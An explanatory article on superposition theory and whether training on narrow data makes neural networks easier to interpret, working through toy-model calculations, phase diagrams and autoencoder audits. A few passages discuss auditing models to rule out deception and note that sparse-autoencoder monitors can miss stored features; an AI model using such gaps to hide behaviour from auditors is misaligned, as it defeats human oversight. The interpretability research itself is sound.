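# Does the number of features in the training data decide how hard a neural network is to read?

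## The argument from narrow data to readable networks

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers many times, using stored weights, to produce an output. Engineers choose the training procedure that sets the weights, but not the weights themselves, so nobody knows beforehand what any part of the finished network does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the parts.

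Researchers found early on that many single units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, which makes the networks hard to read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a unit that activates for pictures of both cats and cars. According to superposition theory, this happens because a network stores more properties of its inputs than it has separate places for, so the properties share places. If so, the breadth of the training data, and not only the network's size, should affect how hard the network is to read. A network trained only on chess games or protein sequences might then be easier to read than one trained on the whole web.

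### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a town council trains a network to sort letters from residents. The network computes in stages called layers. For each letter, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number of neurons is the layer's width, m. A letter may be in French, mention a dog or complain about parking. A property like these is a feature if the network represents it.

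When m = 2, we can plot the activations for a letter as a point on a sheet of paper. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which gave the theory its present form, treats each feature as a direction on that sheet. A French letter moves the point in the French direction, a letter about a dog moves it in the dog direction, and a French letter about a dog moves it by the sum of the two. We read a feature back by measuring how far the point lies along its direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) regards this picture as a useful approximation and not a universal law, since researchers have also found features that no single direction captures.

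Two directions at right angles fit on the sheet without interfering with each other. If French lies along the first neuron's axis and dog along the second's, each neuron has one meaning and is monosemantic. The parking feature then has no free axis. The network can leave it out, or it can spread the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. The second arrangement is called superposition. The network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and a later layer can still read each feature. French is now at (1, 0), dog at (−0.5, 0.87) and parking at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes with all three features and the second's with two of them, so both neurons are polysemantic.

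Reading has also become less exact. A letter that only mentions a dog gives 1 along the dog direction and −0.5 along each of the others. The −0.5 is interference, and a later layer can easily remove it by replacing negative numbers with zero (ReLU). Interference does more harm when a letter is about both a dog and parking, because it reduces each reading to 0.5, half the true value. A French letter about a dog and parking gives zero in every direction, the same as a letter with no features.

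How much interference sharing causes depends on how often features appear in the same letter. If each feature is present with probability p = 1/100, independently of the others, about 3 letters in 10,000 contain two or more. At p = 1/2, half of all letters do. The sparsity of a feature, S = 1 − p, is the probability that it is absent, so sharing causes little interference when sparsity is high. A feature's importance also matters. Importance is the weight given to representing the feature correctly in the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). A feature that hardly affects the loss may not be worth any interference.

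Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. Many features of text are also extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models can recognise several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably account for less than one in a million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

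Counting polysemantic neurons does not measure superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose we take only the French and dog features, each on its own axis, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. French moves to (0.71, 0.71) and dog to (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both features. There is still no superposition, because the two features occupy two dimensions, their directions remain at right angles, and each feature can be read back perfectly.

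In the simplest networks that Elhage and colleagues study, the rotation does not even change the output. If the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, the output depends on W only through the product WᵀW. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, changes the product to WᵀOᵀOW, which equals WᵀW. An observer looking at the neurons would call one network clean and the other confused, although both compute the same function.

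Whether the neuron axes are worth studying therefore depends on the layer. Where the network applies an operation such as ReLU to each neuron separately, a rotation changes the result, so there is some reason to expect training to line features up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and they generally reserve the word "neuron" for layers that have one. A transformer's residual stream, the running total to which its layers add their results, has no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

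Even a privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature. Bereska and Gavves list noise during training as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons, because it can lead a network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes how a network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)² and (x − y)² and taking the difference. Its neurons then respond to x and y together, although the problem has only two dimensions and needs no superposition.

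In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder (a rule for turning activations back into feature values) must recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

### From fewer features to an easier audit

The hope for narrow training runs in four steps:

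1. Narrow data contain fewer features than broad data.
2. With fewer features to represent, a network of the same width uses less superposition.
3. With less superposition, more neurons have a single meaning.
4. A model whose neurons have single meanings is easier to audit.

Each step sounds reasonable but can fail. Step 1 concerns breadth, the number of distinct features in the data, not the number of examples. A thousand random web pages are broader than a billion chess games. But a narrow domain can still contain many fine distinctions. A council that receives only letters about dogs no longer needs a feature for parking, but it may have good use for forty features about breeds, leads and barking.

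The gap between steps 1 and 2 is the difference between the features in the data and the features that a network stores. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical environment with 10 million features and a model of width 10,000. The model might represent only 10 of those features and not need superposition, or it might represent a million and be unable to avoid it. The data alone do not determine how many it represents. Training on fewer domains removes candidates, but the network may use the freed space for finer distinctions that were not worth storing before.

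Step 3 runs into the rotation problem, because the absence of superposition allows clean neurons but doesn't guarantee them. The step also assumes that superposition is what makes real neurons polysemantic. In a November 2026 survey of the evidence, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were no more features than neurons.

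Step 4 assumes that a person can recognise the one thing a clean neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues themselves describe a case where this might fail, in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's narrow system for predicting protein structures. If AlphaFold has discovered some important chemical structure, people may not understand it at first. A neuron that responded only to that structure would be monosemantic, but an auditor would not be able to interpret it.

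### Who has made the claim

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) state the hope most clearly, in *On the creation of narrow AI*. In a list of possible safety benefits, they write that narrow systems may "be easier to understand mechanistically". The hedge is their own, and their experiments address the separate problem of how to create such systems at all. The paper discusses superposition as one explanation of why features spread over many neurons, which makes it hard to cut a single skill out of a general network. Near the end, they also hope that a network's computation on any one task "will be reducible to something less complex", but this hope concerns a broad network doing one task, not a network trained on one task.

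Elhage and colleagues had already considered a similar argument. In their small networks, features that tend to occur together often settle at right angles to one another, which suggests that a broad model might look readable on a sufficiently narrow slice of its inputs. They doubt that this helps with safety, because a safety claim has to hold across the full range of training inputs and for inputs outside it. The first part of this objection is weaker for a narrowly trained model, whose full training range is narrow, but users can still give it inputs unlike anything in its training data.

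Two other sources praise narrow systems for being easy to control, rather than for having readable internals. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) calls both AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower "easy to control". Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes the Go-playing program AlphaGo as "narrow and very controllable", but associates human understanding with systems built from several components, some of which may remain black boxes. People can control a lawn mower without reading its circuits, so neither remark bears on step 3 or step 4.

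*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) mentions linguists and cognitive scientists who argue for "smaller, more interpretable models", but their point is about size. A small network trained on a wide range of data may well be more crowded than a large one trained on chess. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, comes closer to the argument from narrow data. It argues that narrow development offers "concrete ways" to deal with explainability, but concedes that the internal workings of most machine learning models do not correspond to human-readable rules. The safety benefit it describes comes largely from the developer specifying the task, inspecting the data and checking the outputs against known answers.

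The four-step argument combines the hope that Michaud and colleagues express with the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues describe. None of these works argues for all four steps.

### Three meanings of "opaque"

Some of the disagreement about whether narrow models are more transparent arises because "transparent" has more than one meaning. A network can be opaque in the sense that nobody can label its neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to label them in GPT-2, an older language model, by having GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7 per cent.

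A network can also be opaque because nobody can read a feature's value from the activations, even when the feature's direction is known. Whether the value can be read depends as much on the decoder as on the network. If k is the number of features active on one input, then in the theoretical models that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations can succeed with a width roughly proportional to k. Restricting the data to one domain doesn't necessarily lower k, because even a single chess position can have many properties at once.

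Finally, a network can be opaque because nobody can list all its features. Elhage and colleagues care most about this meaning because they want to be able to rule out behaviours such as deception. One example is enough to show that a model sometimes deceives, but showing that it never will requires a claim about everything the model can compute. A complete list of features would be a large step towards such a claim, and would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to look for. In a layer with a privileged basis, no superposition and features aligned with neurons, the list of features is the list of neurons. With superposition, researchers do not know the feature directions or even how many there are.

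A network can be readable in one of these senses and not in another. The rotated council network fails the labelling test but passes the other two once someone finds the rotation. An auditor needs only a reliable readout to monitor one known feature, but needs the list to rule out unknown behaviour.

The usual tool for drawing up such a list is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts the m activations into a much longer row of numbers, most of them zero, then rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions, one for each nonzero number. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many directions at once. Researchers hope that the learned directions match the features of the original network.

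A sparse autoencoder only estimates the features. The researcher chooses the length of the row, so the number of directions the autoencoder finds is not a count of the features. It can also split one feature into several. Barez and colleagues point out that such methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so a successful run does not prove the theory. More troubling, Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

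The cases test different steps of the argument. A calculation with two features in one dimension, and small autoencoders with more features than dimensions, test step 2 under ideal conditions. Features that occur together, as in medical text, test whether step 2 still holds outside those conditions. Cutting a text corpus from a hundred domains to one tests step 1, and trained networks of varying width and task difficulty test steps 2 and 3. A game-playing agent trained on few or many levels directly tests whether narrow data leads to readable features, against a rival "diversity hypothesis" that varied training makes features readable. Models trained only on proteins, board games, stories or code test steps 3 and 4. Attempts to build narrow models test an assumption behind all four steps, that a narrow model can be capable.

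## Two features in one dimension

The simplest test of step 2, that fewer features mean less superposition, uses two features and a layer with one dimension. Suppose the council's network must summarise each letter in a single number, h. A later layer must compute from h whether the letter is in French (f₁) and whether it mentions a dog (f₂). Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The two features are independent, and each is present with probability p.

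The network could use h for French alone and ignore dogs. It could also store both features, in opposite directions along the same line:

h = f₁ − f₂

French raises h by 1 and a dog lowers it by 1. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal. Shi and colleagues analyze it using a decoder built from ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder estimates French as ReLU(h) and dog as ReLU(−h).

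### The four possible letters

| Letter | Probability | h | Estimates (French, dog) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| French only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Dog only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

Only a French letter about a dog causes an error. The two features cancel, so h is zero and the decoder outputs zero for both. Both estimates are wrong by 1, so the expected error is 2p². If the network represents only French and always outputs "no dog", it is wrong by 1 whenever a dog appears, so its expected error is p. Sharing the dimension is better when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2.

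This comparison is a little unfair to the network that drops a feature because, as Shi and colleagues point out, that network could output the dog feature's average, p, instead of zero. Its error would then fall to p(1 − p), and sharing would have the lower error only when p is below 1/3. But outputting the average requires a bias, a constant added before the ReLU, and the sharing network could use one too. When h = 0, the letter has both features with probability q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). If the decoder uses ReLU(q + (1 − q)h) for French and ReLU(q − (1 − q)h) for dog, it outputs q for both when h = 0 and is exactly right when h is 1 or −1, provided p is at most 1/2. When both networks have a bias, the threshold returns to 1/2.

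| p | Drop dog, answer 0 | Drop dog, answer p | Share | Share, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The choice depends on such details at p = 0.4 but not at p = 0.01, because at p = 0.01 sharing cuts the error about fiftyfold under either rule.

### Linear and ReLU decoders

Suppose an auditor tries to detect French from h with a linear decoder, which can multiply h by a number and add a constant but has no ReLU. The best such rule is p + h/2. At p = 0.01, it gives 0.51 for a French letter that doesn't mention a dog, 0.01 for a letter with neither feature, and −0.49 for a letter that mentions a dog but isn't in French. Neither of the last two letters is in French, but their outputs differ because any linear rule whose output rises when a letter is in French must also give a lower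 output when a letter mentions a dog.

The usual score for a decoder is R², the share of a feature's variance that it explains. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. For the best linear decoder, R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), its covariance with h is also p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so

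R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2.

The p cancels, so a linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. The plain ReLU decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.4 the fraction is only 0.33, which is worse than the linear decoder.

The linear decoder's total error over both features is p(1 − p), the same as if the network dropped one feature and always answered with that feature's average. So without the ReLU, sharing the dimension doesn't reduce the error. Elhage and colleagues likewise conclude that a linear network of any size gains nothing by representing more features than it has dimensions.

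Whether French counts as readable here depends on which decoders we allow. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it to a chosen accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. It classes antipodal pairs read by a ReLU as non-linear. The earlier result that a linear decoder needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of active features comes from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026).

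Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to a linear decoder does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can hold. Their result applies to decoders that must be right for every allowed combination of features. It therefore does not contradict the council example, where the ReLU decoder is right on average because the combination it gets wrong is rare.

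An auditor's tools can miss features in the same way a badly chosen decoder does. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to store 32 artificial features in 8 dimensions, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. In two pairs of features, the network stored one feature in the opposite direction to the other, and the autoencoder gave each pair a single unit. Each unit was active whenever one feature of its pair was present, but in none of 500 samples containing the other. The standard test of whether an autoencoder has found a feature compares directions and ignores their sign, so it counted the missed features as almost perfectly recovered. A monitor built on those units would have missed them. Bal could still strengthen each missed feature in the network's output by setting its pair's unit to a negative value, so the direction was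 correct and only the readout failed.

### What trained networks do

The calculation shows which arrangement has the lower error, but training might not produce it. To check, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

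The network either dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension and dropped the first. A map of these outcomes, called a phase diagram, broadly matches a calculation that compares only three sets of weights: [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1].

Sharing suits features that are both rare and of similar importance, as the on/off letters show. Let French have importance 1 and dog have importance I. Sharing then gives a loss of (1 + I)p², dropping dog gives Ip, and dropping French gives p. If dog is the less important feature, sharing gives the lowest loss when p < I/(1 + I). The threshold is 1/2 when the features are equally important. It falls to 1/11 when I = 0.1, because sharing risks errors on an important feature to keep one that hardly matters. When I = 10, French is the less important feature, and the threshold is again 1/11.

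As p falls below the threshold, the best weights jump directly from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a first-order phase change in physics, such as water freezing.

### The confused regime

Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out biases, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. Besides the three candidates, he found another arrangement that he called the "confused feature" regime. When sparsity is low and both features are important, the best weights are nearly equal, at about 0.71 each, so both features push h in the same direction.

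With those weights, both estimates equal (f₁ + f₂)/2. The network reads a letter with both features correctly, but it reads a letter that is only in French as half French and half about a dog. The antipodal network reads letters with one feature correctly but fails on letters with both. It makes sense that the confused arrangement does better when the features are usually present together. Its directions overlap, but it isn't superposition in Shi and colleagues' sense, because no decoder can tell from h which of the two features a letter has.

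Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, calculated that when the two features are equally important, the antipodal arrangement becomes the best solution once sparsity exceeds about 0.42 (p below about 0.58). This threshold differs from those for the council's letters partly because features in these networks take any value between 0 and 1 when present. If French has the value 0.9 and dog 0.2, the antipodal network computes h = 0.7 and misses each feature by only 0.2, so having both features present causes less error.

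Both arrangements are local minima of the loss at every sparsity, so any small change to the weights increases the loss. Training can therefore settle in the worse one. McGrath noted that near a transition, fewer starting points can lead to the better solution than to the worse one.

The confused regime arises largely because the network has no biases. With a bias, the network could represent one feature and output the average value of the other. This would give exactly the same expected error as the confused weights when the features are equally important, and a lower error when they are not.

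The boundaries also move when the model's task changes. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that must compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons, instead of storing the features and reading them back. A feature can still be ignored, get its own dimension or share one, but the condition for sharing involves kurtosis, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Below a kurtosis of 3, the value for a bell curve, each additional fraction of a dimension helps more than the last, so the best network gives a feature a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, the returns diminish and sharing becomes possible. Rarer features have higher kurtosis. If a feature's values spread evenly around zero when it is present, sharing requires p < 0.6.

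Two networks trained on the same data can differ in how much their features share dimensions. When Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with three different activation functions, the size of the sharing region depended on the network and the function. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the two-feature experiment with a penalty on large weights and shows that the sharing region shrinks as the penalty grows. Storing two features takes more weight than storing one, and if the penalty is strong enough, the network stores neither.

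### The number of features and their sparsity

The number of features determines whether there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. With one feature and one dimension, the feature never has to share, however rare it is. Bal tested this with 20 features in 20 dimensions, at seven levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99. Every feature got its own dimension at every level, and the loss was close to zero.

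Bal's first attempt seemed to show the opposite. After 1,500 training steps at a sparsity of 0.99, about 82 per cent of the features appeared to share dimensions. The overlap disappeared when training continued to 8,000 steps. A rare feature appears in few training examples, so the network takes longer to separate it from the others, and an undertrained network can look like one in superposition.

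When there are more features than dimensions, the network does better to drop some features if they are common, and to let them share dimensions if they are rare, meaning that sparsity is high. With 40 features in 20 dimensions, Bal counted about a quarter of the features as having their own dimension at a sparsity of 0.3, and none at 0.8 or above. At zero sparsity, Bal's measure counted all 40, which is impossible in 20 dimensions. Bal warns that the measure can give the highest score to a feature with almost no weight, so it can count dropped features as having their own dimension.

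An auditor who finds no superposition could make a similar mistake by concluding that the training data contained few features, when the network had dropped most of them.

Step 2 therefore needs the condition that the features left in the data fit into the available dimensions. Otherwise, removing features doesn't end the conflict, and the outcome depends on how common and how important the remaining ones are. The trade-off also appears in much larger toy models. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* that the loss in such models grows in proportion to the number of active features when the network drops most features, and roughly with the square of that number when it represents them all.

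## An autoencoder with more features than dimensions

When two features compete for one dimension, the network can only share the dimension or drop a feature. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, training also determines how many features the network keeps, and step 2 of the argument depends on that number. Data with fewer features will make a layer less crowded if the layer stores every feature. But if the layer drops the features it can't hold, removing some of those from the data changes nothing.

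Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. They used artificial data because nobody has a list of the true features of real text to check against. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is absent (xᵢ = 0) with probability S, called its sparsity. Otherwise, xᵢ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features are independent, and in most runs they all have the same sparsity. One can think of x as the activations of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature, which the autoencoder is trained to reproduce using fewer dimensions.

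The autoencoder computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has m rows and n columns, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The network writes each feature into h along its direction and reads it back along the same direction. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

As in the two-feature case, the bias b lets the network output a dropped feature's average value. A negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference in the output for a feature that the network keeps.

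### Feature benefit and interference

Without the ReLU, and with inputs that follow a bell curve, the loss behaves like a sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Elhage and colleagues call the first term feature benefit. It falls to zero for a feature whose direction has length 1, so representing more features reduces this term. The second term, interference, grows when the directions of two features overlap. Because of interference, a linear network gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions.

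The ReLU changes the second term. When features are very rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one, so the loss on those inputs matters most. If the one active feature has the value 1, that loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The ReLU turns a negative overlap into zero, so the overlap adds no error. A small positive overlap also adds no error if the bias is negative enough to cancel it.

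Five equally important features in two dimensions illustrate the drawback of such a bias. When each is present with probability 0.05, the trained network arranges their directions as a regular pentagon, so neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a positive dot product. If every direction has length 1.20 and every bias is −0.45, the network reconstructs a lone feature of value 1 exactly and outputs zero for the other four. But it reconstructs a lone feature of value 0.5 as only 0.28, because the bias lowers the true signal along with the interference. Trained networks use a weaker bias, which reduces the signal less but lets some interference through.

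The pentagon also shows how a network drops a feature. Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features gradually rarer and found that the other four moved into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly. The four common features formed two opposite pairs, and the layer no longer represented the fifth.

With hundreds of features, several are usually active at once. At n = 400 and p = 0.01, the average input contains four. The one-feature formula still works better than this suggests, because the network often divides its features into small groups that do not overlap. Two features in different groups can be active together without interfering. Features in an opposite pair do interfere, but both are active on only one input in 10,000.

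### Twenty features in five dimensions

The first runs had n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, and each feature was 70 per cent as important as the one before it. Elhage and colleagues measured two quantities for each feature. The first is the length of the feature's direction, which is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it does not. The second is the total overlap of the other features with that direction, which is zero if the feature has a dimension to itself.

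At p = 1, the ReLU network gave the five most important features one dimension each and dropped the other fifteen. A linear network did the same at every sparsity. As p fell, the ReLU network began to store additional features, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at the highest sparsities.

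The results of a run with n = 80 and m = 20, in which importance fell by 10 per cent from each feature to the next, looked like a larger version of those from the smaller run. Both runs have four features per dimension, so they show that the result does not depend on the size of the network, but not what happens when n changes and m stays the same.

### How many features a layer keeps

To remove the effect of importance, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important features and gave the autoencoder 30 dimensions to represent them. They estimated how many features it represented by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since each represented feature contributes about 1. Dividing the number of dimensions by this total gives the dimensions per represented feature.

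As sparsity increased, this number fell unevenly. It stayed near 1, where each represented feature uses a whole dimension, and then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. At 1/2, the features had formed opposite pairs. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reproduced the curve with independent code.

An average of 1/2 could hide large differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues also defined a dimensionality for each one:

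Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has Dᵢ = 1/2. Each of the three features in the council network, which are 120 degrees apart, has Dᵢ = 2/3, and each feature in a pentagon has Dᵢ = 2/5. The values of Dᵢ in the trained networks clustered at such fractions, although Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is partly a peculiarity of their model.

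The dimensionalities of all the features cannot add up to more than m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 such autoencoders to check how close they come to this limit. They kept n at 1,024 and varied m from 16 to 512 and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The total was close to m throughout. Trained networks therefore use nearly all their dimensions, whether or not features share them, and sparsity determines how many features those dimensions represent.

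### When more features make no difference

Elhage and colleagues found that the number of features in the data, n, hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions, m. This is the most important result for narrow training, and it appears in their explanation of why they chose n = 400 and m = 30. Doubling m doubles the number of features the network learns, so the number of features per dimension stays the same. They show the curve for only one choice of n and m, but a short calculation shows why the result is plausible.

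Suppose all features are on/off and equally important, and the layer can either give a feature its own dimension or store two features in opposite directions. It outputs zero for any feature it drops. If it gives m features a dimension each, its expected error comes entirely from the n − m dropped features:

(n − m)p

If it fills every dimension with a pair, it drops only n − 2m features but makes an error of 2p² in each pair:

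(n − 2m)p + 2mp²

The second error is smaller by mp(1 − 2p). The number of features cancels out, so the choice depends only on p, provided there are enough features to fill the pairs. A dropped feature adds nothing to h, so it cannot interfere with the features the network keeps. It adds a fixed error to the loss, which does not change the best arrangement of those features.

For a layer with m = 30 and p below 1/2, the best arrangement of this kind is:

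| Features in the data, n | Features kept | Features dropped | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| 400 | 60 | 340 | 2 |

If the council's letters contained 400 such features, removing 300 of them would leave the layer as crowded as before. The crowding would begin to ease only below 60 features, and would end at 30. Above 60, removing features would reduce superposition only if it also made the remaining ones common enough that sharing dimensions no longer reduced the autoencoder's error.

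The relative importance of features affects which ones the network drops. Bal stored 32 features in 8 dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, with each feature 10 per cent less important than the one before. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the 10 least important. Removing those 10 from the data would probably have changed the network's internals very little.

The limit of two features per dimension comes from allowing only pairs. Trained networks can pack features more tightly, and they do so as features become rarer. The ratio of n to m at which extra features stop mattering therefore depends on p. In text, where many features are extremely rare, the limit could be far above two. Elhage and colleagues derive an upper bound on this limit that rises almost in proportion to 1/p.

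### The July 2026 audit

Bal's audit varied the number of features and their sparsity separately, which the original runs did not do. Bal kept m at 20, set n to 20, 40, 80 and 160, and trained three networks at each of seven sparsities, with all features equally important. The table gives the fraction of features that Bal classified as having their own dimension when n was larger than m.

| Sparsity S | n/m = 2 | n/m = 4 | n/m = 8 |
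|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Bal's results, sharing takes over at a higher sparsity when the ratio of features to dimensions (n/m) is higher. At a sparsity of 0.3, about three quarters of the features already shared when n/m was 2, but none did when it was 4 or 8. Bal's main text also places the transition later at the higher ratios, but in the caption to these results Bal writes that a higher ratio requires less sparsity.

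The values of 1.00 are impossible with only 20 dimensions. They arise because the audit's formula has ‖Wᵢ‖² in the numerator, where Elhage and colleagues have ‖Wᵢ‖⁴, so Bal's measure can count dropped features as having their own dimension. In Bal's example, a feature scores 1 with weights a millionth the size of the others', but it would score almost zero under the original definition.

A score well below 1 still shows that directions overlap more than they would in the best linear network, so the table gives a rough idea of when sharing begins. Doubling n/m from 4 to 8 hardly changed the result at any sparsity. This fits the claim that extra features stop mattering, but only with regard to when sharing begins.

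When features were very rare, the number of features sharing each dimension still depended on n. With 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99, Bal found that the network represented all of them, eight per dimension. Its loss was 0.136, whereas a network that always output zero would have a loss of about 0.53, and one that stored only 20 features perfectly would have about 0.47. The network could presumably also represent all the features if there were only 80, so halving the number in the data would have halved the number per dimension.

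Bal presents this case as a possible new regime, "diffuse sharing", because every feature scored only 0.08. The average squared length of the directions was 1.40, so the original definition gives about 0.11. If 160 features divided 20 dimensions equally, each would have at most 0.125, so the case looks like ordinary sharing among many features. Estimating the number of represented features from squared lengths would give 224, though only 160 exist. The estimate is too high because networks lengthen their directions to compensate for negative biases.

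In the audit, undertrained networks at n = m appeared to be in superposition when they were not. A researcher who compares a narrow model with a broad one should likewise check that both have finished learning their rare features, because a difference in training could otherwise look like an effect of the data.

### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues used the limit on total dimensionality to develop a theory of how a network divides its dimensions among features. They call the fraction of a dimension a feature receives its capacity, which Shi and colleagues show is the same quantity as Dᵢ. The network has m units of capacity to divide, and no feature can receive more than one.

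In the network with the lowest loss, capacity goes to the features where it reduces the loss most. If returns diminish, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a dimension of its own if a little more capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount even when the feature already has a whole dimension, and it gets no capacity if the reduction would be smaller even when it has none.

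Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for their network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ². Here the coefficient vᵢ plays the part of importance. For features that average zero and have a variance of 1, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where κ is the kurtosis, which rises as features become rarer. The formula again balances feature benefit against interference. A large κ gives more weight to representing each feature correctly, so the network accepts more overlap.

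When κ is above 3, so that returns diminish, there is a threshold λ, which depends on all the features and on m. A feature gets its own dimension if vᵢ is above λ, and nothing if vᵢ is below 2λ/(κ − 1). Between these values it shares. The upper limit is (κ − 1)/2 times the lower one, so rarity widens the range of features that share. If a feature's values spread evenly around zero when it is present, κ = 1.8/p, which gives:

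| p | κ | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 89.5 |

At p = 0.5, features share only if their coefficients are nearly equal, but at p = 0.01, a feature can share with another whose coefficient is almost 90 times larger.

This model behaves differently from the autoencoder as n grows. When κ is above 3 and all n features have the same coefficient, each receives a capacity of m/n, however large n is. The network stores each feature more weakly as n grows, but never drops any. With m = 30 and p = 0.01, it gives each of 400 features about 88 per cent of its correct strength, and each of 4,000 features about 40 per cent. In this task, removing features from the data always leaves more capacity for the others.

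The difference probably arises because one active feature in the autoencoder disturbs the output for every feature whose direction overlaps its own, and the ReLU and biases can remove only so much of that error. In the sum of squares, interference comes from products such as xᵢxⱼ, which are zero unless both features are active, so an additional rare feature adds little error.

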